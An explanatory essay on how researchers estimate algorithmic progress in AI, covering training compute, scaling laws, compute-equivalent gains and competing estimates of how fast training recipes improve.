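# Algorithmic progress estimates and what they say about AI researchers' contribution beyond compute

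## Training compute, recipes and the two kinds of search

AI models have improved since 2020 because developers train them with far more computing power and with better methods and data. Computing power is easier to measure. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, the amount used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or some 10,000-fold in total. Methods and data have no such natural unit, so researchers measure their improvement indirectly, by how much less computing power a newer method needs to match an older result. They usually call this improvement algorithmic progress, but Anson Ho points out in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a newsletter for Epoch AI, that it also includes better data, which may account for most of it.

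Whether estimates of algorithmic progress measure what researchers contribute to AI beyond buying more chips depends on what happens during training runs and between them.

### What happens in a training run

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Its input is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Before training, the parameters are random, so the predictions are useless.

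Training needs a score for how bad the model's predictions are, called the loss. For a single token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. If that probability was one quarter, the loss is about 1.39, and if it was one, the loss is zero. The model's overall loss is the average over many tokens. Image classifiers use the same kind of loss, with the correct label in place of the next token.

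Gradient descent is the procedure that brings the loss down. The computer runs a batch of text through the model, calculates the loss, and then works out for every parameter how the loss would change if that parameter were slightly larger. These slopes together make up the gradient. Each parameter then moves a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

θₙ₊₁ = θₙ − η∇L(θₙ)

Here θₙ stands for all the parameters after n steps, ∇L for the gradient of the loss, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Each step uses a new batch, and nobody chooses the value of any individual parameter. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), a typical run took 250,000 steps, with about half a million tokens in each batch.

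### Counting the compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a run takes. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. For language models there is a rule of thumb that needs only two quantities, the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

C ≈ 6ND

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. When a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in roughly two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating the gradient means working backwards through the same function, which takes about twice as many operations, adding four more. Kaplan and colleagues used this accounting in 2020, and *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of studying scaling, still does.

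In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, the training run took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. In mid-2026, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run then known, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 850 times as much.

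The rule is rough and needs adjusting for newer models. Many are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, so N has to be the number of active parameters. Trinity Large, an open-weight model from Arcee AI, has 400 billion parameters but activates 13 billion per token. With 17 trillion training tokens, that gives 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the figure in *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data. The count also changes for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model generates answers and gradient descent makes the better-scoring ones more likely. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass to generate each token, another to evaluate it with a reference copy of the model, and the usual training computation. The total is about 10N operations per generated token, compared with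 6N per token in ordinary training.

### What a recipe contains

The recipe is everything developers decide before the training run starts: the architecture (the form of the function whose parameters gradient descent adjusts), the optimizer (the exact version of the update rule), settings such as the learning rate, the ratio of data to parameters, and the data itself. "Model recipe" here means all of this except the data.

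Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) describe a current recipe in some detail in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*. Their tokenizer has a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens. Three of every four layers in the model use only nearby text, and the fourth uses all of it. The team chose the Muon optimizer because a model learns more from each token with it than with AdamW, the common alternative. The training text mixes curated web pages with synthetic data, and the mixture changes during the run. Very little of this was new, and the team took most of the components from other groups' papers and credited each one.

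Changing the training recipe can improve a model substantially even when compute stays the same. Gopher, an earlier model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, just over one token per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute budget, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times as much text. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher across a large range of tests. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge, more than seven points higher than Gopher.

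### What a scaling law says

Hoffmann's team knew how to divide the budget because it had fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from model size, amount of data or training compute. The simplest kind has compute alone on the right-hand side. Kaplan and colleagues found that, for models of the best size for their budget,

L = (C₀/C)^0.05

where L is the loss, C the training compute and C₀ a constant fitted to the data. This is a power law, and the striking thing about it is how small the exponent is. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by only about 11%. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times the compute, roughly a millionfold increase.

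No such formula can hold indefinitely, since text is never perfectly predictable and the loss cannot fall to zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length account of deep learning theory, accordingly gives the basic law with a floor, L = L∞ + kC^−α, in which only the part of the loss above L∞ shrinks. Hoffmann and colleagues split that part in two:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the floor on the loss. The second term is the penalty for too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for too little data. The best use of a fixed compute budget balances the two penalties.

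Scaling laws are curves fitted to experiments, and they hold for the recipe and range of sizes that produced them. A different recipe can lead to very different advice on model size. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times more compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times more tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues, after training more than 400 models, concluded that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2 each. They attributed part of the disagreement to Kaplan's group using the same learning rate schedule for runs of every length, which made training on less data look worse than it was. In the two years between the papers, several developers built very large models and trained each on about 300 billion tokens.

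The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives the resulting rule of thumb, about 20 tokens per parameter, but stresses that it is optimal only for reaching the lowest training loss on a fixed training budget. Developers who also care about the cost of running the finished model depart from it freely. Qwen3-8B, for example, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or about 4,500 per parameter.

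### Two searches

A finished model is thus the result of two searches. Gradient descent searches over parameters within a run, with the recipe fixed. Between runs, researchers propose changes to the recipe, test them, and keep what works. This is the research loop, and AI systems now also take part in it. The philosopher Grimmer, in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, similarly distinguishes an inner loop that updates parameters from an outer loop that changes the starting conditions from run to run, although his outer loop is itself an algorithm. He notes that a network's final performance depends explicitly on its final parameters and only implicitly on its architecture and settings, which may be one reason the recipe is easy to overlook.

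Gradient descent computes a slope for each of billions of parameters at every step, but researchers have nothing comparable when they search for better recipes. They generally have to train a model and see how well it does. A full-size model is usually too expensive to train more than once, so they experiment on small ones and extrapolate. Arcee's team built two smaller models partly for this purpose, as steps on what it calls a scaling ladder.

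The same team's report illustrates the research loop in practice. The team tried a tokenizer called SuperBPE, which can merge several words into one token. It cut the number of tokens in English text by about 29%, but the resulting models performed no better at the scale of the team's experiments, so the team dropped it. In another case, the first attempts to train Trinity Large were unstable. The team suspected the rule that spreads work among the model's experts (sub-networks, only a few of which are active at a time) and wrote a new rule.

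Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022), in *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*, describe the whole field in these terms. Algorithms vary from paper to paper, later papers inherit features from earlier ones, and some features spread while others die out. On this view, a successful model draws on both its training data and a historical record of what worked and what did not. They also observe that the border between the two searches moves. Researchers once set quantities such as the learning rate by hand, but automatic tuning can now choose many of them.

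Comparing models is a more promising way to estimate how much each search contributes to a finished model's abilities than removing one search to see what remains. Removal doesn't work because an untrained recipe predicts nothing and gradient descent needs something to adjust. Gopher and Chinchilla had the same compute and different recipes, so the difference between them must come from the recipe. Efficiency estimates extend this kind of comparison to many models over many years.

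Some of the interest in the question comes from a dispute over whether AI development resembles natural selection. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence) rejects the idea that an automated search does most of the "real design work". It argues that people write the learning algorithm, so the code corresponds to the genome and the engineers to evolution. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares see more of a likeness. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they describe both gradient descent and natural selection as optimizers that blindly adjust inner parameters to get a required outward behavior, but they add that gradient descent only fleshes out "a fixed skeleton" of operations. If the dispute is about how much gradient descent and human researchers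 each contribute, efficiency estimates seem to offer an answer. They express better recipes in the same unit as bigger training runs, as extra "effective compute", so one could credit the growth in actual compute to gradient descent and the rest to people.

### Three questions

That shortcut treats three questions as one: how much better recipes have become, who or what improved them, and how much searching the improvement took. Efficiency estimates address the first. Chinchilla shows why answering it may not answer the other two.

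We can measure the advantage of Chinchilla's recipe over Gopher's without knowing where it came from, but assigning credit for it is harder. Hoffmann and colleagues found the better ratio by refining a method that Kaplan's group had published two years earlier, and they needed several hundred training runs to do it. A developer with the same ideas and much less hardware might not have found it. When the improvement comes from the data, some of the credit also belongs to the people who wrote or selected the text and, for synthetic data, to the models that generated it.

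Hoffmann's team added little more than one ratio to the recipe, which it chose using a few hundred runs, whereas gradient descent set 70 billion parameters in the final run alone. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* compares the compute used by the two searches for OpenAI's GPT-4, and argues that tuning the architecture and training process probably took less in total than the final run. But neither the number of values set nor the compute used tells us how good the resulting recipe was. A short search can find a large improvement, and Arcee's team found none with SuperBPE despite searching carefully.

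## What effective compute and a compute-equivalent gain are

Chinchilla outperformed Gopher with the same training compute. Researchers measure an advantage like this by estimating how much more compute the older recipe would have needed to do as well. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) makes this estimate for the change behind Chinchilla, from Kaplan's ratio of data to parameters to Hoffmann's. At the scale of the largest models of the time, the new ratio cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of two to four.

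That factor is a compute-equivalent gain. If recipe A needs compute C to reach a given result and recipe A′ needs only C/f, the gain of A′ over A is f. The term comes from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They wanted to compare improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use a calculator, whose benefits show up on different tests in different units. Their procedure starts from a fixed budget:

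1. Train a model with the older method, using compute C, and measure its performance.
2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same compute plus the improvement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ at which the older method would match that better performance.
4. Divide. The gain is C′/C.

Both models should have the best size for their budget, because a wasteful older run would inflate the gain.

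Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain over a fixed reference recipe:

effective compute = f × C

Effective compute is the amount of compute the reference recipe would have needed to match a given training run, so a figure for it means little unless the reader knows what the reference recipe is.

### Reading a gain both ways

Suppose a developer has 10²⁴ FLOP of compute, with which the old recipe reaches a loss of 2.00. A new recipe with a compute-equivalent gain of 3 reaches the same loss with a third of the compute, about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP. The developer could instead use all 10²⁴ FLOP with the new recipe, which amounts to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of effective compute, and get a better model.

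The size of the improvement in loss depends on the scaling law. With the exponent of 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues found, tripling the compute multiplies the loss by 3^−0.05, or about 0.95, lowering it to 1.89. Reaching the same loss with a third of the compute is therefore equivalent to reaching a 5% lower loss with the same compute. Converting losses into a compute-equivalent gain requires raising the ratio of the two losses to the 20th power, so an error of 1% in a measured loss becomes an error of about 22% in the gain.

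A gain of 3 from a single change would be large. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), Henry Josephson quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that frontier companies regularly find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes 2, and very occasionally 10. Six gains of 1.2 would give a total gain of about 3 if their effects multiplied. Amodei also says that companies spend the savings on smarter models instead of cheaper ones, so they mostly use a gain to get a better result from the same budget.

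### Retraining classifiers to match AlexNet

The first careful measurement of this kind in deep learning was of image classifiers, which assign photographs to categories. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much compute later classifiers needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current interest in neural networks. AlexNet was trained on about 1.28 million labelled images from ImageNet, and its five best guesses included the correct label 79.1% of the time. Hernandez and Brown trained the later classifiers from scratch, mostly using existing open-source versions, until they reached that accuracy.

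The count is the number of operations per image, multiplied by the number of images and the number of passes through the collection. Since the images were the same for every model, the gain depends only on the operations per image and the number of passes.

| Model | Passes needed | Billion operations per image | Gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90 | 0.77 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3 |
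| MobileNet v1 | 11 | 0.57 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 24 | 0.14 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 20 | 0.14 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 4 | 0.39 | 44 |

Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to train a classifier to AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Moore's law at its original rate would have made hardware 11 times more efficient over the same period. VGG-11 ended up more accurate than AlexNet but needed 38% more compute to reach AlexNet's accuracy, so better classifiers were not always more efficient.

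The estimate of 44 depends on how the models were trained. AlexNet's accuracy rose only 0.3 percentage points in the last third of its training, and Hernandez and Brown calculate that the estimate would have been 30 if its developers had stopped before then. The newer models' learning rate schedule also affected the result. With the usual schedule, which cuts the rate in sudden steps, many of them matched AlexNet on the 31st pass, just after a cut. A smoother schedule often raised the measured gain by a factor of two to four, with no meaningful difference in final accuracy.

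Hernandez and Brown also used their result to estimate growth in effective compute. They used the term to mean the compute it would have taken to scale up 2012 models to 2018 capabilities with more parameters, more data and some tuning, but "nothing more clever than that". The largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and the efficiency gain over AlexNet had reached 25-fold by 2018. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. They rightly called this part of the paper more speculative, because it applies a gain measured on small image classifiers to the largest experiments of the day, which included game-playing systems.

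Measuring against a fixed old target also leaves out the progress needed to reach that target in the first place, such as the ideas that made AlexNet possible. Hernandez and Brown suggest that scaling up DQN, an earlier game-playing system, until it played Go as well as AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. They think new capabilities like AlphaGo's account for more progress than the savings they could observe, and that the 44-fold estimate for image classification may be a serious underestimate.

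Old targets are still convenient, however. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) illustrate algorithmic efficiency in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* with the amount of training needed to reach the loss of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. That amount had fallen 700-fold by 2026. They note that a fuller account would include performance on actual tasks and the effect of scale.

A ratio like 44 or 700 describes AI progress in general only if there is one agreed measure of performance, the reference recipe could have reached the new result with enough compute, and the gain is the same at every scale.

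### Choosing a measure of performance

Performance is usually measured by loss or benchmark scores. Loss changes smoothly and is easy to extrapolate, but it depends on the text and the tokenizer. For instance, longer tokens are harder to predict, even if the model has learned just as much. Loss is therefore a poor way to compare models across datasets or tokenizers, which is partly why Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran no experiments of their own on either in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

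Benchmark scores are closer to what users care about, but the same improvement can have a different gain on every benchmark. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further on human demonstrations and preferences, is an extreme case. Davidson and colleagues estimate its gain at more than 3,900 for following instructions and more than 130 on some other language benchmarks, with no gain on many others. Any single figure for InstructGPT would depend almost entirely on how one weighted the tasks.

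*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) tried to get around this by fitting scores from 38 benchmarks to a single capability scale. The scale predicts scores fairly well on benchmarks with plenty of data, but the paper acknowledges that capability is not really one number, and the scale misses specialization. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

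Loss and benchmark scores seem to give similar gains for some changes to the training recipe but not for others. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) compared models with different architectures, optimizer settings and training data. Models trained to similar losses on the same data also had similar losses on many downstream tests, even when their architectures were very different. Changing the data altered this relationship. A better optimizer should therefore produce roughly the same gain on training loss and on those tests, but training on text chosen to resemble a particular test could produce a large gain on that test and very little on general text.

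Benchmark scores add a further complication. Most benchmarks mark an answer right or wrong, so a model can assign more and more probability to the right answer for some time before its score changes. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalyzed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases, even after the transformations that researchers use to straighten the curve. Apparently harmless changes to the setup could change the trend completely. Estimating how much compute an old recipe would need to reach a new benchmark score requires extrapolating this kind of trend.

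Developers also prepare their models to pass some benchmarks. In *Training on the Test Task*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) compared 56 language models on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At equal pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by an average of 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. They then gave every model the same additional training on examples of the task, after which the newer models no longer had any advantage.

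The newer recipes' gain on these benchmarks fits the definition, since data is part of the recipe, but expressing it as extra effective compute would be misleading. A larger training run would have improved the older models at many other things too, whereas their developers could have closed this gap with some practice material. Anson Ho, in his newsletter for Epoch AI, thinks tuning to benchmarks should make people only slightly more skeptical of fast progress, because models generalize to some extent, though he wishes he could be more precise. The correction on MMLU and GSM8K was more than slight, at least for models of that period.

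### Results the older recipe cannot reach

A compute-equivalent gain is a ratio, and it is undefined if the older recipe could never reach the new result. Toolformer is a language model with 6.7 billion parameters that was trained to use tools, including a calculator, a search engine and a calendar. It outperformed GPT-3, which was trained with about 20 times as much compute, on tests of factual knowledge, arithmetic and questions about time. Davidson and colleagues therefore put the gain at more than 20, but could not say how much more. There may be no upper limit for some questions, such as what day it is today, because a model can't learn the answer from any amount of old text.

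Limited data can have a similar effect. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a formula that multiplies a compute term by a data term, both between 0 and 1, to give a classifier's accuracy. With unlimited compute the first term becomes 1, so the data term is a ceiling on accuracy. Their central estimates imply that a 2012 recipe trained on ImageNet alone would never get more than about 86% of images right on the first guess. They warn that the formula may not hold far outside the range of their data, so the exact ceiling is uncertain. But if there is any ceiling, the measured gain grows without limit as the target accuracy approaches it and is undefined above it.

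The choice of target therefore matters a lot. Recipes look unimportant when the target is easy, because the old model can reach it with a little more compute, but they seem to account for nearly all the progress when the target is hard. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the pace Hernandez and Brown reported could vary about tenfold depending on the target. Hernandez and Brown had checked a harder target, the accuracy of a later classifier called ResNet-50, and found a halving time of 17 months, almost the same as before. But they measured that progress from ResNet-50 itself, so the check doesn't show how much compute AlexNet would have needed to reach the harder target, or whether it could have reached it at all. For comparisons that give an astronomical number, they recommend looking at the whole curve of performance against compute.

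### Parallel curves

On a graph with compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis and performance on the vertical one, each recipe has a curve. The gain is the horizontal distance between two curves, and it is the same everywhere only if they are parallel. For the scaling law L = L∞ + kC^−α, this means that the better recipe lowers k and leaves the floor L∞ and the exponent α alone. Setting the two losses equal gives

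f = (k_old / k_new)^(1/α)

and C has dropped out. If the new recipe also changes the exponent, C stays in the formula, and the gain depends on how large the training run is.

Researchers often assume the curves are parallel because they don't have enough data to tell whether they are. Ho and colleagues (2025) assumed that multiplying compute by a given factor adds the same amount to capability under every recipe, and said they had too little data to test this properly. They estimated the slope from three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The slopes were 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, and the differences could be noise or a sign that the curves aren't parallel. Ho and colleagues (2024) tried around 90 versions of their statistical model of language-model progress. Three of these allowed for different scaling exponents, and they predicted held-out results about as well as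 the version the researchers chose.

Controlled experiments are more informative, and they show that the gain from at least one important change is not constant. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with the older LSTM, the gain was 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 and 29 at a loss of 4.4. They therefore write the gain as a function of compute, f(C), and use "multiplier" only for its value at a particular compute budget.

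## Estimating how fast recipes improve

A compute-equivalent gain compares two recipes. To estimate how fast recipes improve, researchers need to know how this gain grows each year across a whole field. Retraining hundreds of old models to find out would be far too expensive, so most estimates use models that other people have already trained and described. For each model, researchers need a release date, a measure of performance and enough information to work out the training compute.

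Researchers can estimate a rate from such data in two ways. They can fit a scaling law that includes the date, or they can pick a level of performance and track the smallest amount of compute anyone has used to reach it so far.

Some studies report a halving time, the number of months in which the compute needed for a fixed result falls by half, while others report the factor by which that compute falls each year. A halving time of T months corresponds to a factor of 2^(12/T) a year, so eight months is about 2.8×, four months is 8× and two months is 64×. An error of two months therefore changes the yearly factor much more when the halving time is short.

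### A scaling law with a date in it

Erdil and Besiroglu introduced the statistical method in 2022, for image classifiers. In their formula for accuracy, which multiplies a compute term by a data term, both terms also depend on the year. The compute term rises with

α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × ln(compute)

so one more year has the same effect as multiplying the compute by e^(α_year/α_compute). They fitted the formula to more than 100 models tested on ImageNet. They took at most three models from any paper and left out later re-implementations of old models, because newer software might have improved these without anyone noticing.

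The two coefficients were almost equal, at 0.159 and 0.154, which on their own would imply a halving time of about eight months. The paper's estimate is nine months, or 2.5× a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. Hernandez and Brown had found a longer halving time of 16 months by retraining classifiers, but Epoch AI points out in its summary of the work that 16 months is well inside the interval.

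Ho and colleagues (2024) then applied the idea to language models. They started from Hoffmann's scaling law and let the penalties for too few parameters and too little data shrink every year:

L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−α_year(Y−Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−β_year(Y−Y₀))

L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the floor on the loss. A, B, α and β are constants, as in the original law. Y is the model's publication date and Y₀ a reference year. The new constants, α_year and β_year, are the rates at which the two penalties shrink over time when N and D stay the same.

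To get a halving time from this, take the data term and move the time factor inside the power:

B / (D × e^((β_year/β)(Y−Y₀)))^β

The expression in the outer brackets is the effective amount of data, meaning how much text a recipe from the reference year would have needed to do as well. It doubles when (β_year/β)(Y−Y₀) equals ln 2, so its doubling time is

T_D = (β/β_year) × ln 2

The same steps give T_N = (α/α_year) × ln 2 for parameters. Since compute is about 6ND, the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data, and therefore

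1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

T_C is the doubling time of effective compute. It is also the halving time of the compute needed for a fixed loss.

In the published estimates, β_year is 0.038 and β is 0.030, so effective data grows at a rate of about 1.27 a year and doubles every 6.6 months. For parameters, α_year is −0.001 and α is 0.083, so the growth rate is practically zero. Adding the two rates gives 1.25 a year, which means a halving time of 6.6 months, or a factor of 3.5 a year. When Ho and colleagues refitted the formula to many random resamples of their data, the median halving time was 6.1 months.

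The fit doesn't establish that almost all the progress came from learning more from each token. Resamples with a higher α_year tend to have a lower β_year, and neither is statistically significant on its own. Anson Ho says in his Epoch AI newsletter that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shifted most of the estimated progress to better use of parameters, while the overall rate was much more stable.

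### What went into the language estimate

Ho and colleagues collected results for about 400 language models on three standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia and an older one called Penn Treebank. About 231 of the models, published between 2012 and 2023, came with enough information to use. The results were in perplexity, which is e^L, so they were easy to convert into losses but harder to make comparable.

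Early models often split text into whole words, while later ones split it into pieces of words. In one case this change alone cut the perplexity of an otherwise unchanged LSTM by about 30%, which could make progress around the time of the first GPT models look faster than it was. When Ho and colleagues added a term for vocabulary size to check for this, they got a halving time of 5.5 months, not very different from their original estimate. Changes in training data can also lower perplexity. Adding Wikipedia and other high-quality sources to the training data of a small copy of GPT-3 reduced its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 8.27 to 5.59. If such sources became more common over the years, the formula would count their effect as algorithmic progress.

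A more basic difficulty is that developers scaled up their models and improved their recipes at the same time. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation makes the two effects hard to separate. Their method can do so only to the extent that models with similar compute appear in different years. They also tested whether progress had sped up by letting the rate change at the start of a chosen year. Only a change at the start of 2017 made a pronounced difference, but they had too little data to rule out smaller changes.

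A halving time of 7.5 months, compounded over the nine years from 2014 to 2023, gives a gain of about 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues did not observe a gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data. They argue that this is to be expected, since early researchers probably didn't train models with enough compute for the comparison, but they also say that the absence of such a gain raises questions about extrapolating the trend over so many years. Gundlach and colleagues later attributed much of the 22,000-fold gain to improvements that grow with the size of the training run.

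### Why the interval widened

In the first version of their paper, posted in March 2024, Ho and colleagues reported a halving time of about eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. In the version that appeared at the machine learning conference NeurIPS later that year, the estimate was still about eight months, but the interval was 2 to 22 months. The range for annual improvement therefore widened from roughly 1.8–5.3× to 1.5–64×.

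Most of the difference between the two intervals comes from which result was put in the abstract. The older interval came from the paper's preferred formula alone, which gave 8.4 months with a range of 4.5 to 14.3. That range covers uncertainty about the constants in the formula but assumes that the formula has the right shape. The newer interval pools estimates from many formulas, which gave 7.5 months with a range of 1.7 to 22.5. The first version of the paper already contained a similar calculation for the ten best formulas, and its range, 1.5 to 17.6 months, was nearly as wide. Anson Ho also mentions updated data as a reason for the wider interval.

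The wider interval seems the better guide, since nobody knows which formula is right, although Anson Ho and colleagues are skeptical of the interval's fastest rates. Parker Whitfill, a researcher who has also criticized the method, later found a bug in the study's code. Ho says the bug didn't change the numbers very much.

### Following the cheapest model

The other method measures progress without a scaling law. Researchers choose a level of performance, list the models that reach it by release date, and keep each one that used less compute than every earlier model on the list. They then plot the compute of the remaining models on a logarithmic scale against release date and fit a line, whose slope gives the rate of progress.

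This method is appealingly direct, but very few models set a record at any one level. Ho and colleagues tried a version of it in an appendix to their 2024 paper. They found that the compute needed to match the model Megatron-LM halved every 11.7 months, and the compute needed to match ALiBi halved every 16.6 months. Both rates are slower than their main estimate, though inside the wider interval. They didn't rely on these results because the
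 results depend on the level chosen and on a handful of models.

Aaron Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, used the method on models released between March 2023 and September 2025. He distinguishes between catching up, which means matching an earlier model's capability with less compute, and progress at the frontier, which is the improvement in the most capable models that comes from better recipes. Catching up could well be faster, because later developers know that the capability is achievable and can train on the outputs of the first model to reach it.

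Scher took compute estimates from Epoch AI and measured performance with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which at the time averaged ten benchmarks. He drew a line for every fifth point on the index and got twelve slopes. The median was a 16-fold reduction in compute per year. A weighted average on the logarithmic scale, with weights he chose, gave 57-fold, which he rounds to 60. The individual slopes ranged from about 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year. The slowest came from just two models released five weeks apart, and he gave it no weight.

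One commenter objected that the results were mostly due to Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, two models whose developers had supposedly used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient recipes. If the first model to reach a level used compute inefficiently, almost any competent successor will look like rapid progress. In an example from Scher's own write-up, Grok 3 was the first model in his data to reach 45 points, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did it about a week later with much lower estimated training compute, which is too soon for recipes to have improved by an order of magnitude.

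In reply, Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted average fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. He also noted that the lines at 30, 35 and 40 points, which involve neither model, had slopes of 16× to 26× a year. The commenter accepted that the original claim was wrong, but added that a drop from 57× to 44× after removing two models was still significant. Both points seem right and are a good reason to prefer the median, which doesn't depend on how extreme the steepest line is.

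The rate may also be too high for reasons that removing individual models doesn't address. Developers tune newer models to benchmarks more, and the index favors skills that hardly anyone trained for in 2023. Newer models also often reason at length before answering, so they can score well with less training but more compute per answer. Scher doesn't consider this a major problem, because answering usually takes little compute in absolute terms. Still, part of the measured saving comes from shifting compute from training to answering.

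Overall, he estimates that catching up proceeds at about 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. To make this testable, he took DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025 with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and forecast the least compute that would reach 65 points a year later. His central forecast was 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a 20-fold reduction. The commenter's was 3 × 10²³, a reduction of about 13-fold, so they disagreed more about what could be learned from the method than about what would happen.

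### Measuring progress on stitched benchmarks

Both methods are limited because most benchmarks are too hard for old models and too easy for new ones, so no single test can compare models many years apart. Ho and colleagues (2025) built a capability scale from 38 benchmarks partly to address this problem, and used it to estimate the rate of algorithmic progress in two steps.

They first modelled capability as

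capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k is the payoff from more compute and b is the quality of the recipe. For k they used the average slope of the three Llama generations, 0.168, since models in the same generation share a recipe and should differ only because of compute. They then calculated b for other models and found that among the most capable models of their time, leaving out distilled ones, it rose by 0.297 a year. Over a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of

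e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The estimate depends heavily on k. If more compute adds little capability, better recipes must account for more of the improvement. Using only the second Llama generation gives 4× a year, while using Llama 3.1 gives 20×, and Ho and colleagues couldn't explain why Llama 3.1 was so different. With statistical uncertainty included, the range is 1× to 50×. Tracking the models with the best recipes at each date, instead of the most capable models, gives a central estimate of 9×.

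They also tracked the models that used the least training compute at each capability level, much as Scher did, and found a median of about 10× a year with a range of 2× to 400×. They considered this less reliable than their main estimate because they had so little data. Scher is unconvinced, since their main estimate depends on a value of k from only twelve models. He also sees no principled reason to leave out distilled models. He has a point about catching up, because developers can learn from existing models. But a developer trying to build the most capable model yet has no stronger model to distill from, so leaving out distilled models makes sense for estimating progress at the frontier.

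### Amodei's guess and double counting

People inside the leading companies know details of their recipes that outsiders have to infer. In 2025 Dario Amodei wrote that a paper from his team had put algorithmic progress at about 1.68× a year in 2020, which is equivalent to Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time. He thought the pace had probably increased a lot since then and guessed it was "maybe ~4x/year".

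Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, finds this hard to believe. Four times a year for seven years would be a gain of about 16,000. Commenters replied that Amodei had given 4× as the current rate and not as the average since 2018. Byrnes accepts that the rate may have been lower before, but still reads the statement as implying at least 3,000× over the period. He thinks much of it is double counting and gives two examples:

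- A company buys more chips, and the larger network is harder to coordinate, so the share of their capacity that it can actually use falls from 60% to 40%. Its engineers get the share back up to 60%. If the company calls this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and also counts all the new chips as extra compute at the usual 60%, it counts the same capacity twice.
- A company buys chips that can do faster arithmetic with less precise numbers, and its engineers adapt the training code so that the model hardly suffers. Costs fall by a factor of 1.3. The lower cost already shows up in the price-performance of the hardware, so it shouldn't count again as a better algorithm.

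Amodei's wording gives the objection some support. He measures gains in dollars and includes more efficient ways of running a model on the hardware. Just before giving his higher guess, he also says that the 1.68 figure leaves out efficiency and hardware. But nobody outside the company knows what Amodei counted, including Byrnes, who says he has no experience training language models.

The amounts may also be modest. One of the commenters collected figures showing that a large training run in 2019 achieved 30% of theoretical capacity and later ones achieved between 38% and 55%, less than a twofold increase over six years. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* likewise found that savings in FLOP track savings in training time well, and that other software improvements look minor by comparison.

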